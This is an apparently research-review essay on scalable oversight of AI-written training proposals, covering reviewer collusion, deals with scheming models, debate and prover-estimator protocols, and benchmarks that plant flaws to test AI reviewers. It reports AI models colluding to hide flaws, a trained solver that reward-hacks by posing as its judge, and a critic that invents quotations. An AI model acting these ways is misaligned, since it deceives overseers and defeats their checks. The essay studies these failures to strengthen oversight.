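The economic models assume that the inspector doesn't care whether the factory dumps its waste, which is why the factory has to offer a bribe. Ortner and Chassang allow for inspectors who dislike lying, but not for inspectors who want the crime to succeed. Suppose the inspector in the example would pay £7,000 to see the waste dumped. An expected loss of £6,000 would no longer prevent a false report, even if the factory offered nothing. Mixed wages would also help less, because this inspector would have no reason to hide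 their wage from the factory in the hope of a larger bribe.

Whether a copy of the proposer would collude with it as a reviewer depends on what the proposer wants. If the proposer wants its successor to have a certain trait, a copy with the same weights may well want that too. The two could then trust each other without a deal, since each would be doing what it already wanted. But if each instance wants only a high score on its own task, a reviewer rewarded for finding flaws has a strong incentive to report the proposer. *A taxonomy of barriers* also notes that a model may act as if it has different goals when it receives different prompts. The copy that reviews a proposal therefore might not share the aim of the copy that wrote it.

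A reviewer from another model generation is less likely to share the proposer's aim. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that two misaligned models probably have different goals if training could have produced any of a wide range of goals. It suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by changing major parts of the training data between generations. The argument seems reasonable for models trained separately, but less so if one model learned from the other's outputs.

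### Whether promises are credible

A promised reward is useful only if the reviewer believes the developers will pay it. Redwood Research considers distrust the main obstacle to deals with early schemers, which it defines as scheming models with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model can expect a more capable one to replace it, so it may have little to lose by accepting payment for evidence of its own misalignment. But a model isn't a legal person and can't sue if the developers don't pay. Redwood Research therefore suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the model's interests. The model would then depend mainly on the trustees, who might also break their word.

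Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes another difficulty. People control so much of what a model sees and remembers that a reviewer can't easily tell a real offer from an invented one. If developers test reviewers with false offers, and later models learn about this from their training data, those models will have more reason to doubt a real offer.

*A taxonomy of barriers* is more optimistic about credibility and recommends deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term. Some reports on training proposals suit such deals better than others. If a reviewer reports that a dataset contains test questions, developers can confirm this quickly and pay at once, but if it reports that the data will make the successor less honest, they may need a trial training run to find out.

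A confession of past collusion could be even harder to confirm. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI may have no convincing evidence that it is misaligned, and suggests paying something for an admission and more for proof. Tirole's supervisor doesn't have this problem, because the evidence in his model is always genuine and the principal can verify it.

### What nobody has measured

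No one seems to have published a measurement of how often AI reviewers collude with proposers over training proposals, or of how much a reward would reduce this. Developers can score a reviewer on cases whose answers they already know, but a poor score could have several causes besides collusion.

The probability that developers will eventually discover a false approval is also unknown, and the necessary reward depends heavily on it. In the factory example, if the regulator discovered one false report in a hundred instead of one in four, each inspector would need to have £600,000 at stake instead of £24,000. The probability may be fairly high for a dataset that contains test questions, because a fresh test would expose the inflated score. For a dataset that gives the successor a trait nobody tests for, the probability could be so close to zero that no realistic reward would be large enough.

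## Critique and debate by separate instances

If developers can't trust a copy of the proposer to approve the proposer's work, they can ask it to argue against the work instead. A separate judge, either a person or a trusted model, then decides whether the objections are sound. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, because it can check the objections itself, and checking an objection usually takes less skill than finding the flaw.

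Researchers compare three ways of informing a judge. In a critique, one model writes a case against the proposal. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, though some experiments don't allow questions. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and can reply to each other. Suppose a model proposes 4,000 training examples and claims that none comes from a test. A critic might name one that does. A consultant would defend the claim, and the judge would hear no opposing argument. In a debate, the proposer could reply that the example comes from an old version of the test, and the critic could respond.

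### Why one flaw can be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a method of oversight. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, but the opponent only has to find one part that fails, and the judge only has to understand that part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that a function in a long program returns the wrong value. The program's author traces the calculation step by step. The critic picks out a step that uses a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

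Debate can also settle questions too big for the judge to check directly. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 and gives a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and whether that last number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

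In general, the first debater should win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

where $q$ is the question, the $x_i$ are the statements and $H$ is the judge's verdict. In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the debater has an answer that still convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters can lead a judge who only does quick checks to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP, the problems for which the judge could check a single written solution.

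The central claim doesn't fit training proposals perfectly. A single false step refutes a proof, but a dataset of 4,000 examples is rarely worth rejecting over one wrong answer. So the critic also has to show the flaw matters, which is harder for a judge to check. The claim fits best when the proposer has said something never happens, as with the test questions.

### Arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

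In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that this may be impossible, a problem researchers now call obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim broken into parts, only one of which is false. Neither debater knows which one, so the opponent can only guess.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but the opponent doesn't know which one to challenge.

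Something similar could happen with training data. A proposer might argue that because each batch of examples is harmless, the whole dataset is too. A critic might have good general reasons to doubt this but be unable to name a harmful batch, because models can pick up traits from data that looks unrelated to those traits. The difficulty is greatest when the developers have only the argument to go on. If a trial training run has already gone badly, they can reject the dataset without knowing which examples caused the problem.

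A reviewer may find a flaw that takes too long to explain. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a dishonest debater can exhaust the judge's patience with misleading arguments that need long rebuttals.

It isn't clear how often obfuscation occurs in practice. Barnes reported that it arose naturally in experiments, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found no significant problem with it when debaters could quote evidence from a text. The paper warned that obfuscation might be more of a problem on harder questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still treats it as the main way debate could fail.

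### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply is a new set of rules from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One model, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. In the next round, the models repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human settles the last round.

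Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in each round is

$$s\,(z-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability and $s$ is 1 if the prover says it is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome $z$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. (Until the last round, the estimator's next set of probabilities determines $z$.)

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and the estimator gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a range at random and says 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Under the original rules, an opponent who had to guess the false range would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain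 very small while using computing power comparable to the prover's.

An honest prover must also be able to win, and this requires stronger assumptions. It has to know the right answer to every subclaim in its argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

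$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes $\rho$ equal to 4. But the claim that all 4,000 training examples are harmless is false if even one is harmful. Each example could have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being the harmful one while the conclusion is certainly false, so $\rho$ is 4,000.

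That limitation is serious because a safety argument for a dataset may well depend on a claim of this kind. The protocol saves work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. A prover might do better with several independent pieces of evidence, such as trial training runs, that would still support its conclusion if one were wrong.

The number of subclaims in each round also has to be small, because each additional subclaim multiplies the estimator's computation by roughly eight. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate with $d$ levels. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, this is only 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect in noisy training. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the proposal even if it is good. This is safer than accepting a bad proposal, but it could mean losing valuable improvements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected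 an error in an early version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises the main results from 2024. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people find bugs in code, although the critic sometimes invented problems. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. When another team used weaker models as judges and let them see the whole problem, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy. A reviewer of training data can have access to all of it, but a large dataset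 is too long to read, so a critic that quotes the relevant part may help for the same reason that debate helped in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. One instance of a strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. Another instance, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

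They scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy (%) | Checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
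| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the number of correct solutions it rejected changed little.

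Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Developers who choose a very weak judge because they trust it may therefore find that it can't use a critic.

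A single critique was about as good as a full debate. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening positions agreed with judges who saw the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, using a second consultant still did worse than debate, so the benefit came from having a critic and not just from more computation.

### Training models to debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a judge's verdicts as the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. In the debate version, the solver model also learned to criticise solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's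 was 0.25, so what one gained the other lost.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic as training continued. Without one, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. The stability is valuable because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

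The solver and critic shared the same weights, so the result shows that a copy can be a useful critic despite having similar weaknesses, at least in maths. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every case by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

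The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for persuading the judge that they were wrong, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. A critic trained this way might raise false objections to many good training proposals, so developers shouldn't reject a proposal on its objections alone.

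Finding an error and convincing a judge of it are also different skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on correct answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The study divided 507 people among five conditions. The table shows the percentage of judges' answers that were right.

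| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

People's accuracy rose 16 points to 57.6% after debate, while a separate group went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But guessing would produce 50%, and the debate group's final score comes from 53 right answers among 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the score could be chance. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance too.

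The title is also too negative about AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and all five larger models were more accurate after debate than the people were. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.3% to 50.8%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds for good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled that conflict.

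Using several judges improved accuracy more for people than for AI models. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. In three-member panels of copies, outnumbered judges who were right gave way 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time.

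### Whether task, judge or training explains the differences

The results depend on the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to different judges, and the effect ranged from a gain of 16.3 points for people to a loss of 24.8 for Gemma. Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge was much easier to exploit. General ability doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, then one rose and the other fell. Whether the judge checks the arguments may matter more, as it seemed to in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but Carro and colleagues didn't measure this.

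The task probably matters too. A judge can test a program on the critic's example or repeat a step of a calculation, but when judging a claim about an unfamiliar technology, it can rely on little besides its prior knowledge and which side sounds more plausible. None of the three studies used the same judges for both kinds of task, so this explanation is untested.

Neither the May nor the October experiment trained the debaters, so training can't explain why their results differ. The August study did use training, which allowed it to find a benefit that the others couldn't, because only a model in training can gradually learn to exploit its judge. But training doesn't guarantee that benefit. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge, and they suspect the problems were too easy for the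 model.

### Reaching agreement instead

Models may be able to resolve some disagreements without competing against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two models look for their main point of disagreement and change their answers if the other was more convincing. A weak judge then chose the final answer. The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first.

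| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2 |
| Both models advise separately | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.6 |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 21.3 points for one pair of models and 4.3 for the other. But developers would have done slightly better by taking the stronger model's first answer, if they knew which model was stronger. The judge also contributed very little. In a check, a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

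Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. This assumption is reasonable for finding ordinary mistakes, but it removes much of the protection a judge should provide when reviewing a model's proposal for its own training. If the proposer and its copy agreed to hide a flaw, this judge would almost certainly accept their answer. The experiment also left out questions on which both models started with the same wrong answer, and a copy is especially likely to share the proposer's mistakes.

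### How many checks are enough

When a critic names a copied test question, the judge needs to check only that example, but if the critic finds nothing, the judge still has to decide whether to accept the dataset. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) describes a protocol for such decisions. The person reviewing a claim requests one small check at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. If time runs out first, the default is to reject the claim.

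The protocol limits the chance of accepting a false claim, however persuasive the model is, provided each check has a known chance of exposing the problem. Random selection can supply that chance. If 160 of the 4,000 examples are copied from a test, a randomly chosen example has a 4% chance of being a copy. The probability that $n$ checks all miss is $0.96^n$, which falls below 5% after 74 checks. If only one example is a copy, the same confidence would take nearly 12,000 random checks, so the judge would do better to check the whole dataset.

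More checks also give a good proposal more chances to fail by mistake. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good examples, a clean dataset will pass all 74 checks only about 48% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 93%. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantees for any task that has suitable error rates, but they haven't measured how reliably people carry out the checks. Their simulations used only language models, and accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

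### A critic challenges a proposed dataset

Suppose the 4,000 examples are medical questions and answers meant to make a successor's advice clearer. The proposer says that it wrote every question itself, that a standard handbook supports the answers, and that the training settings match the last approved run. A critic that has not seen the proposer's reasoning raises five objections.

| Objection | What the judge can check | What remains uncertain |
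|---|---|---|
| Questions 310 to 349 also appear in the developers' test | Whether the 40 questions match the test file | Very little, if the wording is identical |
| Answer 1,212 gives ten times the recommended dose | The dose in the handbook | How many other answers are wrong |
| The learning rate is four times that of the approved run | The two settings files | Whether the higher rate will do harm |
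| The successor will sound certain when it should express doubt | How many of the answers express doubt | Whether training will have this effect |
| The answers will pass on the proposer's preference for one drug company | Whether any answers mention the company | Whether a preference could pass through answers that don't |

A fairly weak judge could confirm the facts behind the first three objections. The objection about the test questions is enough on its own to send the proposal back, because the proposer's claim about them is false and the successor's test score would be misleading. The objection about the dose is more ambiguous, because the proposer might reply that the handbook figure is for children and the question concerns an adult. The judge can settle this by reading the question, and if the proposer is right, its reply has prevented a false alarm. If the answer is wrong, 74 random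 checks would probably find another error, provided at least 4% of the answers have one.

The last two objections are predictions about what training will do. The judge shouldn't accept them just because the critic argues well, or dismiss them just because the critic can't point to a bad example. Developers can test both with a trial training run. They could ask the trained copy 200 medical questions that have no known answer and count how often it says so, then ask it to choose between equivalent drugs from different companies. They should ask the model the same questions before the trial run, so that they don't attribute a habit it already had to the new data.

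## Testing reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals

When a critic objects to a dataset, developers can check each objection, but in ordinary use they don't know what the critic missed or how many bad proposals were approved. Chen and colleagues, for example, confirmed 39 cases of cheating but couldn't say what share of all the cheating that was.

Developers can estimate how many flaws a reviewer misses by using a red-team proposer, a person or model assigned to submit proposals with planted flaws. Suppose a reviewer flags 40 of 50 planted flaws in a month, and human experts confirm that 12 of its other flags were also right. If it catches real flaws at the same 80% rate, there were about 15 real flaws and it missed three. But if the planted flaws were easier to find and it catches only 40% of real ones, there were 30 and it missed 18. The test is therefore useful only if the planted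 flaws resemble the ones developers are worried about. Developers also need to keep a list of the planted proposals so that none of them ends up in a real training run.

### What to settle before the test

The developers should decide what counts as harm before they see the reviewer's verdicts. Ten wrong answers in a dataset of 4,000 are a flaw, but they may not make a model trained on it any worse. The developers might count a proposal as harmful if the trained model states falsehoods at least three percentage points more often than a copy trained on the sound version. Without a rule like this, they may be tempted to dismiss every flaw the reviewer missed as trivial.

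They also need to decide whether the red-team proposer can see the reviewer's instructions and earlier verdicts, and how many attempts it gets. A 90% catch rate against a proposer with one attempt and no such information is a much weaker result than the same rate against one with twenty attempts and access to every verdict. The red-team proposer should also be at least as capable as the models whose proposals the reviewer will judge, since reviewers tend to miss more of a stronger model's errors.

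The test needs sound proposals as well as flawed ones, so that it also measures false positives. The two kinds should come from similar authors and look alike, or the reviewer may learn to recognise the red team's style. The share of flawed proposals can be higher than in practice, which saves money, as long as the reviewer doesn't know this. A person who finds a flaw in every second proposal will start to expect flaws, and so might a model that remembers its earlier reviews.

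Reviewers are hard to compare unless they have the same false-positive rate. Imagine a test with 50 flawed proposals and 450 sound ones. One reviewer catches 90% of the flawed proposals but also flags 30% of the sound ones, so 45 of its 180 flags are right. Another catches 70% and flags 4% of the sound ones, so 35 of its 53 flags are right. The first catches more flaws, but a team that can examine only 60 proposals would probably prefer the second. Developers should choose the highest false-positive rate they can handle, use a separate set of proposals to adjust each reviewer to that rate, and only then compare catch rates.

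Finally, someone other than the reviewer and the red team has to confirm each flaw. For a training proposal, the best way is usually to train copies of the AI system in trial runs, using the sound version for some and the flawed version for others. If the copies behave the same way in repeated runs, the reviewer was right to approve the version the red team meant to be flawed.

The supposedly sound proposals need checking too. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published AI papers. It reported at least one in 99.2% of them. They checked 316 of these reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. A tester who assumed that published papers contain no mistakes would have counted all 263 as false alarms. Most of the mistakes were minor, however, and a reviewer that rejected any paper with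 a mistake would have rejected nearly all the papers.

### Tampered ML

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a sound proposal for a machine learning experiment from a flawed version of it. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs, based on 981 papers that leading conferences had selected for talks or special attention.

To make a pair, a Claude model listed the details of an experiment from a paper, including its data, procedure and controls, and marked anything the paper didn't specify. It then rewrote the list as a proposal. Several separate checks tested whether the list was faithful to the paper and the proposal to the list, and each had to pass a majority of its checks. Next, the model planned a single flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. In one example, the flawed version uses the test data to choose its settings, which inflates the final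 result. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changed 2% of it, or about 20 words.

AI checkers then verified that the edit departed from the paper and changed the experiment that someone would actually run. They also verified that a reader could detect the flaw without seeing the paper, and that the wording didn't reveal which version was altered. If a pair failed a check, the researchers allowed one repair attempt before discarding it. They also removed pairs that some models had already solved, so scores on the benchmark are probably lower than they would be on all the valid pairs.

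The models had to choose the sounder proposal in each pair. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined 7.8% of them, and its score falls to 73.5% if those count as errors.

Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders, so in nearly half the pairs it chose the same position both times. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound version first.

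A preference for the first option does not seem to fully explain these models' errors. Another model read Opus 4.6's reasoning in the cases where it was right in only one order, and found that it had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them. So Opus 4.6 could explain the flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed proposal in the other. Even when models were right in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer if the sound version came second. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation. A developer who uses a model to compare two proposals can at least ask in both orders, and send the pair to a person if the answer changes.

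The models' reasoning also shows that they often noticed the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. On a harder set of 896 pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one version had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw as well. This suggests asking a reviewer to look for one type of flaw at a time. But every pair in the benchmark contained a flaw, and a reviewer that expects one in every real proposal may report flaws that don't exist.

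### How many of the planted flaws were real

AI models built the pairs and did most of the checking, so their mistakes could have affected the benchmark. To estimate how many pairs were valid, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning examine 210 of them. Each person chose the better version without knowing which was the original, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, plus or minus about five percentage points.

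In most of the rejected pairs, the person agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. Some thought both versions were reasonable. This problem is common with planted flaws and is the reason for defining harm in advance.

The invalid pairs make the scores harder to interpret. If 14% of the pairs have no clear right answer, Opus 5's accuracy on the rest could be anywhere from 74% to 91%, depending on how it did on the invalid ones. Some of the models' apparent errors were probably errors in the benchmark, since only 66% of the pairs that three other strong models all failed were valid, compared with 93% of those that all three solved. Opus 5's accuracy on the valid pairs is therefore probably higher than its 77.9% on all pairs.

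Only one person examined each pair, and nobody ran the experiments. Ebadian and colleagues point out that reading can't settle some design questions, and that answering them may require running both versions and comparing the results. Reading is even less likely to settle disputes about training data.

### Why a matched pair is easier than a single proposal

A reviewer given both the original and the flawed version of a proposal can compare them line by line and find the few words that differ. It also knows that one version is worse, so it only has to decide which. In practice, a reviewer usually gets only one proposal of 1,050 words, any of which could matter, and has to decide whether the proposal is good enough.

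Ebadian and colleagues measured some of this difference by having models rate each proposal alone, from 0 to 100, for 1,000 of the pairs. They averaged three ratings per proposal and counted a pair as correct if the sound version had the higher average. Guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 was again the best, but it got only 68.8% right, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Every model did worse than in the individual comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Each model's results on the two tasks were also only weakly correlated across the same pairs (0.17 to 0.26), so a developer can't reliably use a model's results on matched pairs to predict which flaws it will catch in single proposals.

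Even the 68.8% overstates how well a model would do in real review. If a model rates the sound version 62 and the flawed one 60, the pair counts as correct, but a developer would approve both with a passing mark of 50 and reject both with a passing mark of 70. To be useful, a reviewer's ratings must separate sound proposals from flawed ones across many topics, not just between two versions of the same proposal. The natural test is to fix a passing mark and report the share of flawed proposals that fail (the catch rate) and the share of sound proposals that fail (the false-positive rate).

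### A test with 100 planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on whole documents. He and Claude listed 62 kinds of error, including mistakes in statistics and unjustified claims about causes, and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. They made some errors by altering text and others by deleting something a careful reader would want to know. Eleven AI systems reviewed the papers between March and June 2026, and another model checked whether their comments matched the planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

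| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial service) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial service) | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven systems together | 93 | 3,641 |

Small differences in the table don't mean much with only 100 errors. Combining systems made a much larger difference, finding 22 more errors than the best single system. Running the same model three times didn't find additional errors, so the benefit came from using different systems. This fits the evidence that a copy of a model tends to share its mistakes.

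All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and whether they reported everything they measured. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A reviewer can find a wrong number by checking it, but to notice an omission it has to know what should be there. Developers can help by requiring training proposals to use a standard form with a space for each item, such as the source of the data and every change to the settings, because a blank space is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

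The test didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody knows how many of those that didn't match a planted error were correct. Combining all the systems' comments would give a reader 364 per paper, though many are presumably duplicates. The systems that found more errors generally commented more, so some of their advantage may come from raising more objections. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) similarly reports that AI reviews raised more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised than a single human did, but that this advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for length.

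Experts can measure the accuracy of a reviewer's comments by judging every one. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had scientists do this for its own reviewing tool and two others. CMU's tool made an average of 4.7 comments per paper, and the scientists judged 95.5% of them accurate. The other two averaged 11.1 and 18.6 comments, of which 59.8% and 57.6% were judged accurate. The tool that commented most therefore made about 11 accurate comments per paper, compared with 4.5 for CMU's, but it also made about eight inaccurate ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a wasted hour of an expert's time.

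Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, so a few may not be real errors. He also chose them evenly from the different kinds, and real papers may have a very different mix. Catch rates can vary a lot with the set of flaws tested. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in AI papers. Interia Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a study in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in three papers on clinical trials and up to 99% of those in newer trials. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Litvak tested, but standard faults in clinical trials may also be easier to recognise than a missing sentence in a psychology paper.

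In a 2008 study, human reviewers found only 27% of the errors in the three original papers. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon points out in the same article that the comparison is a little unfair to them, because a language model won't stop looking. Nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped once they found a good enough reason to reject the paper. For a reviewer whose only job is to reject bad proposals, stopping there would be a success. A test should therefore state whether the reviewer has to find every flaw or only reach the right verdict.

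### Asking which review people prefer

Other studies ask people or models which of two reviews is better, without planting flaws in the work under review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 124 papers that researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. The papers had 134 human reviews, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better and, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, preferred the AI review in every case. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

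The human reviews were unusually good, so the comparison is demanding. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the style of AI writing, to try to rule out that GPT-5.5 simply prefers that style. When they checked the reviews' claims against the papers, they found that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is useful evidence on false alarms, which Litvak's test lacks.

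But the study can't show how many serious flaws either kind of review missed, because nobody knew what flaws the papers contained. Suppose a proposed dataset gets two reviews. One makes twelve clear, well-organised and accurate points but misses that the dataset contains test questions. The other is one badly written sentence that mentions them. A judge who doesn't know about the test questions would probably prefer the first review, though only the second would stop the developers from adopting a bad proposal.

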